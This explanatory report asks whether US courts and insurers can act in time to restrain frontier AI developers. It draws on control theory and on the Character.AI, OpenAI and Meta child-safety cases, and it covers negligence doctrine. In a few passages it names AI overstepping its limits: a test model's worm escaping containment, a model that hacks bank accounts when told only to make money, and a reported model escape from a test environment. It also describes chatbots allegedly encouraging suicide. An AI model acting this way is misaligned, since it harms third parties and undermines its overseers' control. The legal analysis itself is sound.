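# Courts, Tort Liability and Insurance as Controls on Frontier AI Developers

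## Courts and insurers as feedback controllers

Frontier developers are companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. In the United States, where several of them are based, courts and insurers can put pressure on a developer when its products hurt people. Courts apply tort law, which covers civil wrongs other than breach of contract, and can order the developer to compensate the people it has injured or to change what it does. Insurers sell coverage for that compensation and set its price and conditions. European countries also have both institutions, though some of the rules differ.

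Courts and insurers act mainly after harm has occurred. Someone is injured and sues, and much later they receive compensation or a premium goes up. This is a feedback loop, and control engineering has useful terms for the ways such loops fail. The central question is whether this loop can restrain frontier developers before a catastrophic or irreversible loss. That depends on how quickly it responds compared with how quickly the technology changes, how strongly it influences developers, how much information is lost along the way, and whether any part of it can act before harm.

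### How a feedback loop works

A home thermostat is set to 20 °C. A thermometer (the sensor) measures the room's temperature. The thermostat (the controller) compares the reading with the setting and switches on the boiler (the actuator) when the room is too cold. The boiler warms the room, and when the reading reaches 20 °C, the thermostat switches the boiler off.

*Engineering a Safer World* (Leveson 2011) gives four conditions for controlling any process, whether the controller is a device, a person or an organization. The controller needs a goal, a means of affecting the process, a way of observing it, and a model of how it behaves. A thermostat's model contains only the current temperature, the set point and perhaps a rule for how heating moves the temperature toward the set point, while an air traffic controller needs a very large model. Problems start when the model doesn't match the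 process. For example, if the thermometer hangs above a radiator, the reading stays at 20 °C even when the bedrooms are very cold.

Every loop also has delays, and Leveson distinguishes three kinds. The actuator may take time to respond to a command (dead time), the process may take time to respond to the actuator (its time constant), and the sensor may deliver readings only at intervals (feedback delay). Whether the loop can prevent damage depends on the total delay relative to the speed of the process. Suppose a house is at 18 °C and loses 3 degrees an hour with the heating off, so that it reaches freezing point in six hours and the pipes burst. If the loop has a two-hour delay, the temperature falls to 12 °C, which is unpleasant but does no damage. A seven-hour delay means the heating responds after the pipes have burst, which is too late however powerful the boiler is.

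The strength of the correction, which engineers call gain, also matters. A boiler that is too weak never warms the room, while one that is too strong and acts on old readings overshoots, so the room swings between cold and hot.

Feedback responds to an error that has already happened, while feedforward acts on a prediction. For example, a heating system with an outdoor thermometer can turn on before the cold gets indoors. Leveson notes that long delays may force designers toward some form of feedforward. A pure feedforward system depends on its forecasts because it cannot detect a wrong one. Liability also involves feedforward. A company that holds back a product because its lawyers expect a lawsuit is acting on a prediction, and so is an insurer that charges more because its analysts expect claims.

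### Accidents as failures of control

Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, built an accident model on these ideas called STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes). Older methods of safety analysis mostly look for a chain of failures, in which one part breaks and causes the next to break. In a handbook for engineers, Leveson and Thomas (2018) collect accidents that do not fit this pattern. For example, the software of the Mars Polar Lander had to cut the descent engines at touchdown. When the landing legs unfolded, their sensors produced a false signal, as engineers knew they would. The software treated the signal as touchdown and shut the engines down 40 meters above the surface. No part had broken, but the design lacked a constraint telling the software to disregard that signal. In STAMP, every accident happens because the controls in place did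 not enforce a constraint that the system needed on its behavior.

The model covers organizations as well as machinery. Leveson's hierarchy for a typical safety-critical American industry has Congress and state legislatures at the top. The next level contains regulators, industry and user associations, unions, insurance companies and courts. Below that are company management, then project managers, engineers and operators, and finally the physical process. Regulations, standards, legal penalties and case law flow down to the company, while accident reports, certification data and whistleblowers' accounts flow up. In Leveson's account, people tend to turn to the legal system when no regulator has authority and the public has no other way to make managers take safety seriously. The threat of litigation is one of the constraints on the company from the level that includes the courts.

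The passage most relevant to frontier AI is in chapter 4, on pages 84 and 85, where Leveson observes that time lags can weaken any control loop. Writing or revising a safety standard, for example, may take so many years that the rules lag behind "current technology and practice." A common remedy is to give responsibility to lower levels, which get their information sooner. When technology is changing quickly, the lower levels may have to add to the controls from above or adapt them to the situation. If even the lowest level gets its feedback too late, feedforward or temporary restrictions may have to fill the gap. Leveson's example is from 1994, when two US Air Force F-15s shot down two US Army helicopters over northern Iraq. The jets had new jam-resistant radios that could not communicate with the helicopters' older sets, and a standing instruction to use the older radio technology would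 have made contact possible.

Applied to AI, this advice would put most of the responsibility on the developer. Leveson generally prefers that arrangement because managers have direct control over design, and she treats government as the backstop for companies that cannot or will not ensure safety themselves. The same book shows why that backstop is needed with the case of Merck's painkiller Vioxx, which reached the market in 1999. In March 2000, Merck announced the results of a trial in which Vioxx had doubled the risk of cardiovascular problems compared with an older painkiller, and argued that the older drug was protecting patients' hearts. It withdrew Vioxx four and a half years later, in September 2004. The drug had brought in $2.5 billion in 2003, 11 percent of Merck's revenue. Leveson writes that with incentives of that size, it may be unreasonable to expect drug companies to take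 responsibility for safety without strong outside oversight.

Two feedback loops affected the drug's sales. More prescriptions brought in more revenue, which paid for more marketing, which led to more prescriptions. Reports of side effects should have slowed this growth, but doctors had written millions of prescriptions before the first severe side effects came to light, and by then it was too late. A frontier developer with a popular new model is in a similar position, except that its product changes faster. Leveson estimated that technologies in 2011 reached the market in two or three years and could be obsolete in five. A court that takes five years to reach judgment may be ruling on a model the company no longer sells.

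Lawsuits can be very good at extracting documents even when they are poor at explaining an accident. Extensive litigation over Vioxx exposed many of the drug industry's questionable practices, including journal articles that Merck's own researchers had written and outside academics had signed. But Leveson criticizes the use of blame as a safety tool. To establish who must pay, lawyers and insurers often reduce an accident with many causes to one "proximate" cause, and their choice may reflect who has money or which industry a court wants to discourage. An investigation that stops there leaves the other causes in place for the next accident.

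Several groups have started to apply STAMP to AI, so far in limited ways. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) uses it to list the ways people could lose control of an AI system in operation. The paper covers only a simple control arrangement and does not address whether to train or deploy more capable systems, which is the decision that liability would have to influence. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (De Troya, Enbergs and colleagues, 2026) maps the controls around a Dutch city's welfare-eligibility software with eight participants from the municipality, civil society groups and ombudsmen's offices. The exercise found hazards that the city's public register of algorithms did not reveal, including citizens' inability to contest a wrong decision. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) lists as an open question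 whether STAMP's usefulness carries over to AI. It also notes that one motive for STAMP was Leveson's view that nobody can know the probabilities of accidents in complex systems. If that view is right, insurers would have difficulty setting premiums, which require some estimate of probability.

### What happens in a lawsuit

Most American tort law is state law. A federal court can hear a tort claim when the two sides come from different states and more than $75,000 is at stake, according to U.S. Courts, the federal judiciary's public information service. A lawsuit goes through broadly the same stages in state court as in federal court.

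1. Someone suffers an injury and connects it with a product. Courts do not go looking for cases, so nothing happens until that person, or a business or public body, decides to sue.
2. The plaintiff files a complaint. As U.S. Courts' *Civil Cases* explains, it describes the injury, sets out how the defendant caused it, shows that the court has jurisdiction and asks for a remedy. In federal court the defendant generally has 21 days to answer.
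3. The defendant may move to dismiss, arguing for instance that the complaint states no claim the law recognizes, or that the plaintiff has no sufficient connection to the harm. If the judge agrees, the case can end before the plaintiff has seen a single internal document.
4. In discovery each side must give the other relevant documents and other evidence, and witnesses answer lawyers' questions under oath. Reporters have no right to attend, and what the parties exchange does not become part of the trial record.
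5. Either side may ask for summary judgment, a ruling without trial on the ground that no important fact is in dispute. The two sides may also settle at any point. The overwhelming majority of civil cases end in one of these ways or by dismissal, and the terms of a settlement often stay private.
6. If the case survives, a judge or a jury of six to twelve people hears witnesses and decides it.
7. The court enters judgment, and, as a flow chart from the U.S. District Court for the District of Kansas shows, a dissatisfied party may then file a notice of appeal. Appeal judges mostly review the law and do not hear the witnesses again.

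At trial the plaintiff has to persuade the jury by a "preponderance of the evidence," meaning that the claim is more likely true than not. This standard works like a switch, so a plaintiff with a 40 percent chance of being right about the cause of an injury should recover nothing, and one with a 60 percent chance should recover in full.

What the plaintiff must prove depends on the kind of liability. In a negligence case, the plaintiff must show that the defendant owed them a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and thereby caused harm of a kind the law compensates. Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm it causes however careful it was; the textbook example is blasting with explosives. In control terms, negligence requires judges and jurors to have a model of the process good enough to tell careful AI development from careless. This is hard when engineers disagree and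 courts have several legal tests for fault to choose from. Strict liability mostly requires them only to observe the harm and trace its cause.

A plaintiff who wins usually receives money. Compensatory damages cover direct costs, such as hospital bills and lost wages, and harms without a price, such as pain and mental anguish. If the defendant did wrong but hardly anyone was harmed, the court may award a nominal $1, so an incident that nearly became a disaster can produce almost no correction. In some cases the court adds punitive damages to punish the defendant and warn others, and this warning is a feedforward signal to every other company in the industry.

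Courts can also issue an injunction, which orders a party to do something or to stop. Courts' fastest tools are two kinds of injunction that they can issue before a final judgment. In an emergency, a court can issue a temporary restraining order before the other side has heard of the case, but the order lasts at most 14 days. A preliminary injunction requires notice to the other side and can remain in force until a hearing or sometimes until after trial.

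### What a liability policy does

A liability policy is a contract under which an insurer, in return for a premium, pays damages that the policyholder owes to other people. It usually also covers the cost of lawyers, and the insurer often runs the defense and decides whether to settle. The policy sets a limit on how much the insurer will pay, and it commonly includes a deductible, the first part of each loss that the policyholder must pay. Exclusions are kinds of loss that the policy does not cover. Before selling the policy, the insurer underwrites the risk by deciding whether to take it on, at what price and on what terms.

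An "occurrence" policy covers harm that happens while the policy is in force, even if the lawsuit comes years later. A "claims-made" policy instead covers claims made during its term, which lets the insurer close its accounts for that term sooner and reconsider the risk at each renewal.

Insurance adds a second feedback loop and changes the one that runs through the courts. When an insurer pays part of a damages award, the developer loses less money and so has a weaker incentive to take care, which economists call moral hazard. The insurer has reasons to counter this by adjusting the premium and setting conditions on how the company operates. Because it can do so before any harm occurs, underwriting is more promising than litigation for preventing a catastrophe. But underwriters usually base their forecasts on past claims, which move slowly through the courts. For a new kind of AI system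 with no claims history, the insurer has to price the risk by judgment or exclude it from coverage.

| | Courts | Insurers |
|---|---|---|
| What they observe | Injuries that someone sues over, and the evidence the two sides produce | The company's application, its claims history, and what it discloses before a sale or renewal |
| What they can do | Award damages, issue injunctions, set precedents for later cases | Set the price, limit and conditions of cover; exclude a risk or refuse it; settle or fight claims |
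| How often they act | When someone brings a case, with a final judgment often years after the harm | At each sale or renewal, commonly once a year, and when a claim arrives |
| What they cannot see | Harm nobody sues over, most near misses, and facts that a private settlement keeps out of court | Dangers with no claims history, and facts the company conceals or does not know |

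## How long correction takes: the chatbot injury cases

*Garcia v. Character Technologies* is a good case for measuring how long correction through the courts takes, because it has already gone from a death in 2024 to a settlement in 2026, and the main defendant has since filed for bankruptcy. Character Technologies runs Character.AI, an entertainment service where people talk with chatbots that play characters. It is not a frontier developer, but its co-defendant Google is.

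### From a death to a bankruptcy

Sewell Setzer III, a Florida boy, began using Character.AI in April 2023, shortly after turning 14. His mother, Megan Garcia, alleges that his mental health declined severely soon afterward, according to Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*. He died by suicide on February 28, 2024. Garcia sued Character Technologies, its two founders and Google in federal court in Orlando on October 22, 2024, nearly eight months after his death and about eighteen months after he first used the app.

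In August 2024, Google hired Character.AI's founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, and paid a reported $2.7 billion to license the company's technology. Much of that money went to buying out investors. The people who had led the product's design, and many of those who had financed it, had therefore left before Garcia filed her complaint.

Character.AI announced its first corrections on the day the complaint was filed. It said it would add pop-ups directing users to a suicide-prevention hotline and a notice after an hour of continuous use, and would change what its chatbots said to minors. In December 2024 it announced a separate model for teenagers. It announced all of these changes before any judge had ruled on the case.

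Megan Garcia filed her amended complaint on November 9, 2024, and the company moved to dismiss it on January 24, 2025, according to her testimony to the Senate Judiciary Committee (Garcia, 2025). On May 21, 2025, almost 15 months after the death, Judge Anne Conway let most of the case go ahead. At this stage she had to assume that the alleged facts were true. She held that the app was a product so far as Garcia's claims arose from defects in its design rather than from the ideas or expressions in it.

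The defendants had also argued that the First Amendment's protection of free speech barred the suit. Conway was "not prepared" to hold that a chatbot's output is speech "at this stage," according to an Associated Press report on Middle Tennessee State University's First Amendment site. She allowed the company to assert its users' right to receive that output, so a weaker form of the defense remained. The technology magazine Futurism reported that she dismissed the claim of intentional infliction of emotional distress and kept the product liability claims against the company, the founders and Google.

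The ruling did not require any change to the app, but it made discovery and a trial more likely, which made it more expensive to keep fighting the case. It also encouraged other plaintiffs. The law professor Eric Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, predicted that lawyers would bring more cases because of it, though he doubted that they would necessarily win in the end. The defendants had no automatic right to an immediate appeal, as the free-speech group FIRE explains in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*. The case later settled, so no appeals court answered the speech question, and other judges do not have to follow Conway's ruling.

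Character.AI announced its largest change on October 29, 2025, saying that users under 18 would lose access to open-ended chats by November 25. That was 20 months after Setzer's death. It is hard to say how much the lawsuit contributed, because the company was also under other pressure. Other families had sued by then, the Federal Trade Commission had demanded information from the company in September, and two senators had introduced a bill to ban AI companions for minors the day before the announcement. The company cited news reports and questions from regulators.

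In January 2026, Character Technologies, its founders and Google agreed in principle to settle with Garcia and with families in Colorado, New York and Texas on undisclosed terms, and no jury decided whether the app was defective.

| Date | What happened | Months after the death |
|---|---|---|
| October 22, 2024 | Garcia sues; the company announces its first safety measures | 8 |
| May 21, 2025 | Judge Conway lets most claims proceed | 15 |
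| October 29, 2025 | The company announces an end to open-ended chats for minors | 20 |
| January 2026 | The parties agree to settle | 22 |
| October 12, 2026 | The company files for bankruptcy | 31 |

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy under Chapter 11, which lets an American company keep operating while it reorganizes or sells itself. In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company blamed "legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds" and warned that it would wind down the platform if no suitable buyer appeared. A court filing quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) lists high costs first, then "potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement." Lawsuits clearly contributed, but the company was expensive to run and earned too little, so it might have failed without them.

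Disney agreed to pay $20 million for a license to Character.ai's intellectual property, according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026). The company reported in its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026) that the bankruptcy court approved the bidding rules on November 4. In early December the company announced that a buyer had won the platform at auction for more than $32 million, subject to the court's approval.

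A Chapter 11 filing automatically pauses most lawsuits against the company that files. People with unpaid injury claims must seek payment in the bankruptcy case alongside other creditors, and Character Technologies listed more than 200 parties to notify. If litigation helped bankrupt the company, the correction overshot, because its strongest form arrived almost a year after the company had ended open-ended chats for minors. The threat to the company's survival would have been far more useful in 2023, when it was deciding how to let 14-year-olds use the app.

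### The suits against OpenAI

The next case reached court faster. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide on April 11, 2025. His parents sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court on August 26, four and a half months after his death, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged his suicidal thinking and discouraged him from turning to his family. The Garcia ruling was then three months old, and the Raines also claimed that a chatbot's design was defective. Families and lawyers who have heard of one such case will recognize the next one sooner, so the first stage of the delay probably shrinks as cases accumulate.

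OpenAI also responded quickly. It promised parental controls a week after the complaint and released them on September 29, 2025, between five and six months after Raine's death. As Character.AI had with its first measures, OpenAI acted in response to bad publicity and the prospect of liability, long before a court could have ordered anything.

The lawsuit itself has taken much longer. Raine had used GPT-4o, which OpenAI replaced with GPT-5 as ChatGPT's default model on August 7, 2025, nearly three weeks before his parents sued. OpenAI kept GPT-4o available to paying users until retiring it from ChatGPT in February 2026. A jury in *Raine v. OpenAI* would therefore judge the design of a model that ChatGPT's users can no longer choose. The verdict could not make GPT-4o safer for anyone, but it could still affect how OpenAI designs later models.

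More plaintiffs have followed. Tech Justice Law, an advocacy group that also helped bring the Raine case, filed four complaints with its co-counsel on October 14, 2026. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, count a dozen earlier complaints from the group in California's state courts. Tech Justice Law (2026) says one of the new suits concerns the death of a 15-year-old. California has combined many of the earlier cases in Judicial Council Coordination Proceeding No. 5431, in which one judge handles similar suits from different courts together, and the group expects the new ones to join.

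Coordination saves the parties from arguing the same motions a dozen times, but it can delay early cases while later ones catch up. It is uncertain when the Raine case will come to trial. If it took the median time from filing to trial for civil cases in federal court, the trial would start in June 2028, more than three years after Raine's death.

Suits outside the California proceeding have their own timetables. In Florida, a woman sued over the April 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged the gunman. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that OpenAI has asked a federal court to dismiss the case, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn. Garcia's case had reached the same stage in January 2025.

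### Five years to a settlement with Meta

The states' child-safety case against Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, shows how long correction takes when public authorities with large legal staffs take on a company that can afford to fight, although the case is not about chatbots. *The Wall Street Journal* began publishing reports based on Meta's internal documents in September 2021. *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (Ortutay, 2026) recounts that several attorneys general then investigated, and that a large coalition of states sued in 2023, accusing Meta of deliberately designing features that addict children and of hiding the danger. The trial opened in Oakland in August 2026, and a settlement cut it short a week later, on August 26.

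The settlement came 34 months after the lawsuit and 59 months after the first press reports. The harm the states alleged began before those reports. A child who turned 13 in September 2021 was about to turn 18 when the judge approved new protections for users under 18.

Those protections are substantial. Meta's *Our Agreement With Bipartisan Attorneys General* (2026) describes a default limit of two hours a day across Facebook and Instagram, which teenagers can remove only with a parent's permission. By default the apps will also block teenagers between midnight and 6 a.m. and mute most notifications during school hours. Most of the terms last ten years. Meta had introduced some automatic protections for teenagers in September 2024, while the case was pending, so part of the correction again came before the lawsuit ended.

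Reports of what Meta will pay differ because they count different things.

| Figure | What it covers |
|---|---|
| $17.1 billion | The states' total for the multistate settlement: $12.1 billion guaranteed and $5 billion that depends on other platforms |
| About $18 billion | Meta's own total: $12.7 billion guaranteed and $5.3 billion that depends on other platforms |
| Over $1 billion | A separate settlement with Texas |
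| About $10 billion | The expense Meta expected to record in its accounts for the third quarter of 2026 |

The Arizona Attorney General's Office gives the first figure in its release *Attorney General Mayes Announces Largest Big Tech Settlement in History*, and Gioino (2026) gives the breakdown in *Don't praise Meta 'for what the court orders them to do'*. ABC13 Houston's *Meta to pay Texas $1 billion in child safety case* (2026) reports that Texas had stayed out of the multistate case and made its own deal. Adding the Texas money to $17.1 billion gives roughly Meta's $18 billion. AEI's *Meta's Multistate Settlement over Alleged Harm to Minors and Deception* (2026), a think-tank report, also combines the two deals to reach about $18 billion, so Meta's total probably includes Texas. The states do not agree exactly on the guaranteed part, which Connecticut put at $12.19 billion.

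Meta will pay in yearly installments over ten years. Ten equal payments totaling $12.7 billion are worth about $10 billion today at 5 percent interest, which may explain the accounting charge. The conditional part could take longer or never arrive, because Meta owes it only if YouTube and TikTok adopt similar measures, including a one-hour daily limit, and pay matching amounts. That depends on the outcome of disputes with those two companies.

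### How long American courts take

These cases were not unusually slow. For civil cases that reached trial in federal district courts in the year to June 30, 2026, the median time from filing to trial was 33.7 months (U.S. Courts, 2026). The median was 28.3 months in 2021 and peaked at 35.7 in 2023. It varies widely by district (U.S. Courts, 2026). It was 28.6 months in the Middle District of Florida, where Garcia sued, and 29.9 in the Northern District of California, where the states sued Meta. The Eastern District of Virginia had a median of 18.8 months, and the Eastern District of California had one of 73.3.

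The statistic covers only the time from the original filing to the day the trial begins, according to the notes to U.S. Courts' *Table T-3* (2025). It excludes the time a family needs to connect an injury with a product and find a lawyer, as well as the trial itself and any appeal. For Garcia, adding the eight months between the death and the complaint to the Florida median gives about 37 months from the death to the start of a trial.

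Very few federal civil cases reach trial. Of the 355,243 that ended in the year to September 30, 2025, only 1,462, or about 0.4 percent, ended during trial, according to U.S. Courts' *Table C-5* (2025). Most defendants therefore feel the pressure before trial, through a settlement or a lost motion. But other companies learn the most from outcomes such as a public verdict on whether a design was defective, and these are the rarest and among the slowest to arrive.

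Other countries' courts can be quicker. In England and Wales, the median county court claim above the small-claims level took 54.3 weeks to reach trial in the first quarter of 2026, according to Legal Futures' *County court delays continue to fall, figures show* (2026). However, most of those claims are much simpler than a dispute over how a company trained and tested a chatbot.

### Delay compared with model releases

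Frontier developers release models much faster than courts decide cases. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Opus 4.1 in August, Opus 4.5 in November and Opus 4.6 in February 2026, about one every three months. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, GPT-5.1 in November and GPT-5.2 in December. At Anthropic's pace, a developer would release six or seven models in the 20 months between Setzer's death and Character.AI's restrictions on minors, eleven in the median time a federal case takes to reach trial, and nineteen in the 59 months of the Meta affair.

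Counting versions overstates the problem somewhat, because some releases are small improvements and some corrections outlast the model that prompted them. An age limit or a parental control, for example, is part of the service and still works after the company replaces the model. A correction to one model's training may not carry over to the next, and a court that examines one model learns little about dangers that first appear in later ones. The correction loop is therefore better suited to problems that persist across models, such as minors' access to a chatbot, than to problems that come with new abilities.

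### What delay costs when harm is growing

A simple model shows why growth makes a long delay so expensive. Suppose an AI product causes harm at a rate of h₀ per year when the loop starts, and the rate doubles every T years. After t years the rate is h₀ · 2^(t/T). If correction takes D years and then stops the harm completely, the total harm before correction is the area under that curve from 0 to D:

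h₀ · (T / ln 2) · (2^(D/T) − 1)

With T = 1 and D = 3, the total is about 10.1 times the initial yearly harm. With D = 0.5, it is about 0.6 times. If harm does not grow, the total over a three-year delay is three times the initial yearly harm. The table gives totals, in multiples of the initial yearly harm, for delays similar to those in the cases above.

| Delay before correction | No growth | Doubling every 2 years | Doubling every year |
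|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months (roughly OpenAI's parental controls) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| 20 months (Character.AI's limits on minors) | 1.7 | 2.3 | 3.1 |
| 3 years (a typical wait for a federal trial) | 3 | 5.3 | 10.1 |
| 5 years (Meta, from press reports to settlement) | 5 | 13.4 | 44.7 |

Growth hardly affects the harm in the first row, but multiplies it by nine in the last. The quick, voluntary responses in the Garcia and Raine cases therefore matter a great deal, provided they work. A weak measure after six months may prevent less harm than a strong one after three years, and the date of a press release doesn't show whether the measure was weak or strong.

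The numbers are only illustrative. Nobody has measured a doubling time for harm from chatbots, and it could be much longer than a year or differ between kinds of harm. The model also assumes that a single correction ends the harm, whereas real companies make partial changes along the way. It leaves out regulators and journalists. It also leaves out precautions that a company takes because it expects to be sued, which would lower h₀ from the start. Growth would also slow eventually, if only because a product runs out of new users.

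Its most serious omission is the risk that a single irreversible catastrophe happens before the correction does, because it treats harm as a running total. The same formula can help estimate that risk if h₀ stands for the yearly rate at which such a catastrophe might occur. Suppose the rate starts at 1 percent a year and doubles every year while lawsuits over smaller injuries move through the courts. The chance of a catastrophe before the correction is then almost 10 percent if the correction takes three years, and 0.6 percent if it takes six months.

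## How a court decides whether a developer is at fault

A court finds a developer liable for a harm only if the plaintiff proves every element of a legal claim. Negligence has five: duty, breach, factual cause, foreseeability and a kind of damage that the law compensates. A plaintiff with an independent 80 percent chance of proving each element would win about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). In practice the elements are not independent, since juries usually return one verdict on the whole claim, but a developer can still avoid liability for a genuine harm if the plaintiff fails on a single element.

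### Three hypothetical cases

Three hypothetical cases come from van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*.

- In the careless development case, researchers testing a model ask it to write a computer worm. The worm escapes through a weakness in the company's containment, spreads to millions of machines and causes significant property damage.
- In the autonomous misbehavior case, a user tells a released model to make money, and it hacks into bank accounts. Neither the user nor the developer intended or predicted this.
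- In the intentional misuse case, a company releases a model without carefully evaluating how people might misuse it and without effective safeguards. A criminal uses it to build a worm that they could not have built otherwise, and the worm does millions of dollars of property damage.

Van der Merwe and colleagues think the developer is plausibly liable in all three. Something like the first has since happened. Ramakrishnan recounts in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that an OpenAI model escaped from a test environment and hacked another company's online database.

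### Duty and damage

Everyone has a general duty to take reasonable care not to injure other people, including strangers as well as customers, or damage their property. A developer therefore owes this duty to the owners of the machines that its worm damages.

American courts generally reject negligence claims for pure economic loss, which is financial loss that does not result from injury to the plaintiff or damage to the plaintiff's property. In *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), a lender lost money after relying on an audit report that accountants had prepared carelessly. New York's highest court rejected the lender's negligence claim because the lender had no special relationship with the accountants.

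This rule could bar claims by the bank customers in the autonomous misbehavior case, who lost money but had no property damaged. It could also bar claims by companies that spend heavily investigating an intrusion that destroyed no data. Claims for emotional distress face similar limits. If a chatbot talks to a child in a sexual way and causes severe distress, the child may be unable to recover any compensation under ordinary negligence law.

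Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, proposes a narrow new duty to fill these gaps. Developers would have to take reasonable care not to release AI agents whose actions would be crimes or intentional torts, such as fraud, if a person took them. One reason given is that developers have already promised governments to guard against such behavior. There is also a partial precedent from 2023, when New York's highest court let a fraud victim sue an investment bank for negligently supervising the employee responsible, because the bank knew or should have known of the danger. A developer is more directly connected to the wrong than that bank was, since it made the agent.

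Misuse raises a different problem with duty, because a criminal does the damage. Judges sometimes decide as a matter of policy that a seller has no duty to prevent its customers' wrongdoing. Car dealers, for example, don't have to check whether buyers have valid licenses. States disagree about whether gun manufacturers can be liable for mass shootings, and they could also disagree about whether AI developers can be liable for misuse.

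### Breach

California's standard instruction tells jurors to decide how a reasonably careful person would have acted in the defendant's situation. Many scholars have worried that jurors cannot do this when the case involves a system whose inner workings nobody understands, but Ramakrishnan thinks the worry is exaggerated. In cases about unsafe cars, courts examine the manufacturer's policies, its release decisions and the overall fatality rate. Courts can also judge an employee's mistake without an explanation of how the employee's brain produced it.

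In the careless development case, the jury would therefore hear who checked the containment, what they knew about the weakness, and whether the test needed a working worm. In the autonomous misbehavior case, it would hear how the company tested for hacking before release. Breach is easiest to prove in the misuse case, where the company did no careful evaluation.

A plaintiff may find it harder to get expert witnesses than to understand the model. The experts must explain what careful testing looks like, and many of the people who know either used to work for developers and may still own shares in them, or depend on developers for access to models.

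### Factual cause

The plaintiff has to show that the developer's carelessness, not just its model, caused the injury. If a company skipped some safety tests, for example, the plaintiff has to show that those tests would have revealed the problem and that the company would then have changed the model or held it back. Nobody can establish this by inspecting the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior. The law professor Gabriel Weil argues that this difficulty makes negligence a poor tool for AI.

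Courts have relaxed the rules of proof in similar situations. When a manufacturer fails to warn of a danger, some courts presume that the user would have heeded a warning. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), a federal appeals court went further and said a jury may infer that negligence caused an accident if the act was negligent because it made that kind of accident more likely. A court that followed this approach could let the bank customers' case go ahead without proof of what the missing tests would have found.

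The causal chain is shortest in the careless development case. The misuse hypothetical assumes that the criminal needed the model, but a real plaintiff would have to prove it. That could be hard if the criminal is never identified or if several other models could have given the same help. If the developer ran the model on its own servers, its logs may show what happened, but if it published the weights, the criminal could have run the model privately and left no record. Van der Merwe and colleagues also point out that someone whose bank login is stolen may never learn that AI was involved.

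Fault is also harder to assign when several organizations are involved, because each defendant can blame the others. In one of Ramakrishnan's examples, a university carelessly adapts a developer's model to diagnose rare diseases, and a patient receives a wrong diagnosis. The university may well be liable, but the developer probably should not be unless it had reason to expect carelessness. In other cases the fault may lie with a data supplier, a testing firm or a cloud provider.

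### Foreseeability

A careless defendant is usually not liable for an injury it could not have foreseen. If a criminal causes the injury, courts increasingly treat the crime as an "intervening cause" that ends the developer's liability only if the crime was unforeseeable. Developers have made that defense harder by warning publicly that people could use their models for cyberattacks and biological weapons.

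Each reported incident makes the next one of its kind more foreseeable. The bank-hacking case is easier to bring now that a model has escaped and hacked another company. The law is weakest against the first accident of a new kind, and some catastrophes may happen only once. Judges also sometimes call an injury unforeseeable because holding the defendant liable seems unfair, or limit liability because the total would be "enormous" or "indeterminate." A very large AI accident would give judges reason to do both.

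### When the model's behavior is enough

Normally a plaintiff who has no evidence of carelessness loses before the case reaches a jury. Ramakrishnan proposes an exception called the behavioral malfunction doctrine. If a plaintiff shows that a model behaved in a clearly flawed way, the case would go to the jury, which could find the developer negligent without further evidence of carelessness. In a stronger version, the developer would have to persuade the jury that it had been careful.

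The proposal extends an old rule, *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself"), which lets jurors infer negligence from an accident that ordinarily happens only when someone is careless. The classic example is a barrel of flour falling from a warehouse window onto a passerby.

Courts could define a malfunction as behavior that would be a serious crime or intentional tort if a person did it, violates a clear public expectation of safety, or contradicts the developer's specific intentions for the model. Urging a suicidal user to die would qualify. Ramakrishnan contrasts this with the case of a lawyer who truthfully tells a chatbot that they are researching AI liability, receives information about suicide methods, and later uses it to die by suicide. No court is likely to hold the developer strictly liable for that death.

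The doctrine would help the bank customers most, because they could prove breach by showing that the model stole from them. They would still need the new duty to recover a purely financial loss. The doctrine would help less in the two worm cases, where the model did what someone had asked.

Plaintiffs who don't have to prove carelessness would still want a company's internal documents, because evidence of bad conduct can bring punitive damages. Adam Raine's parents, for example, alleged that OpenAI had compressed months of planned safety evaluation into one week. This motive weighs against the objection that such plaintiffs would have less reason to dig up internal documents, which can inform regulators and the public.

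### Design defects

If an AI model is legally a product, an injured person can also claim that its design was defective. Under the consumer-expectations test, a design is defective if it is less safe than ordinary users expect. Under the risk-utility test, the jury weighs the design's benefits against its risks. In California's version, the plaintiff must first prove that the design was a substantial factor in the harm, and the defendant must then prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. Jurors consider the severity and likelihood of the harm, and the feasibility, cost and drawbacks of a safer design.

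The risk-utility test in product liability is close to negligence, though lawyers often call product liability strict. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* notes that the Restatement, the American Law Institute's influential guide for judges, adopted that test for design defects in 1998.

Courts disagree about whether software is a product. In 2024 van der Merwe and colleagues found that the most common answer was that it is not, unless it is part of a physical product. A Missouri appeals court held in 2025 that Lyft's ride-hailing app is a product, and the court in *Garcia* took a similar view of Character.AI. In 2023 a California state court held that social media platforms are not products, but let negligence claims proceed.

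Product liability is attractive mainly because it can relieve the plaintiff of proving fault. The law professor Catherine Sharkey, a prominent supporter, argues that choices such as how a company cleans its training data and tests its models can support a product liability claim. Ramakrishnan replies that developers discover a model's weights through automated training rather than design them. Asking jurors about an "alternative design" could distract them if the real failure was that the company tested too little or its staff missed signs of misuse.

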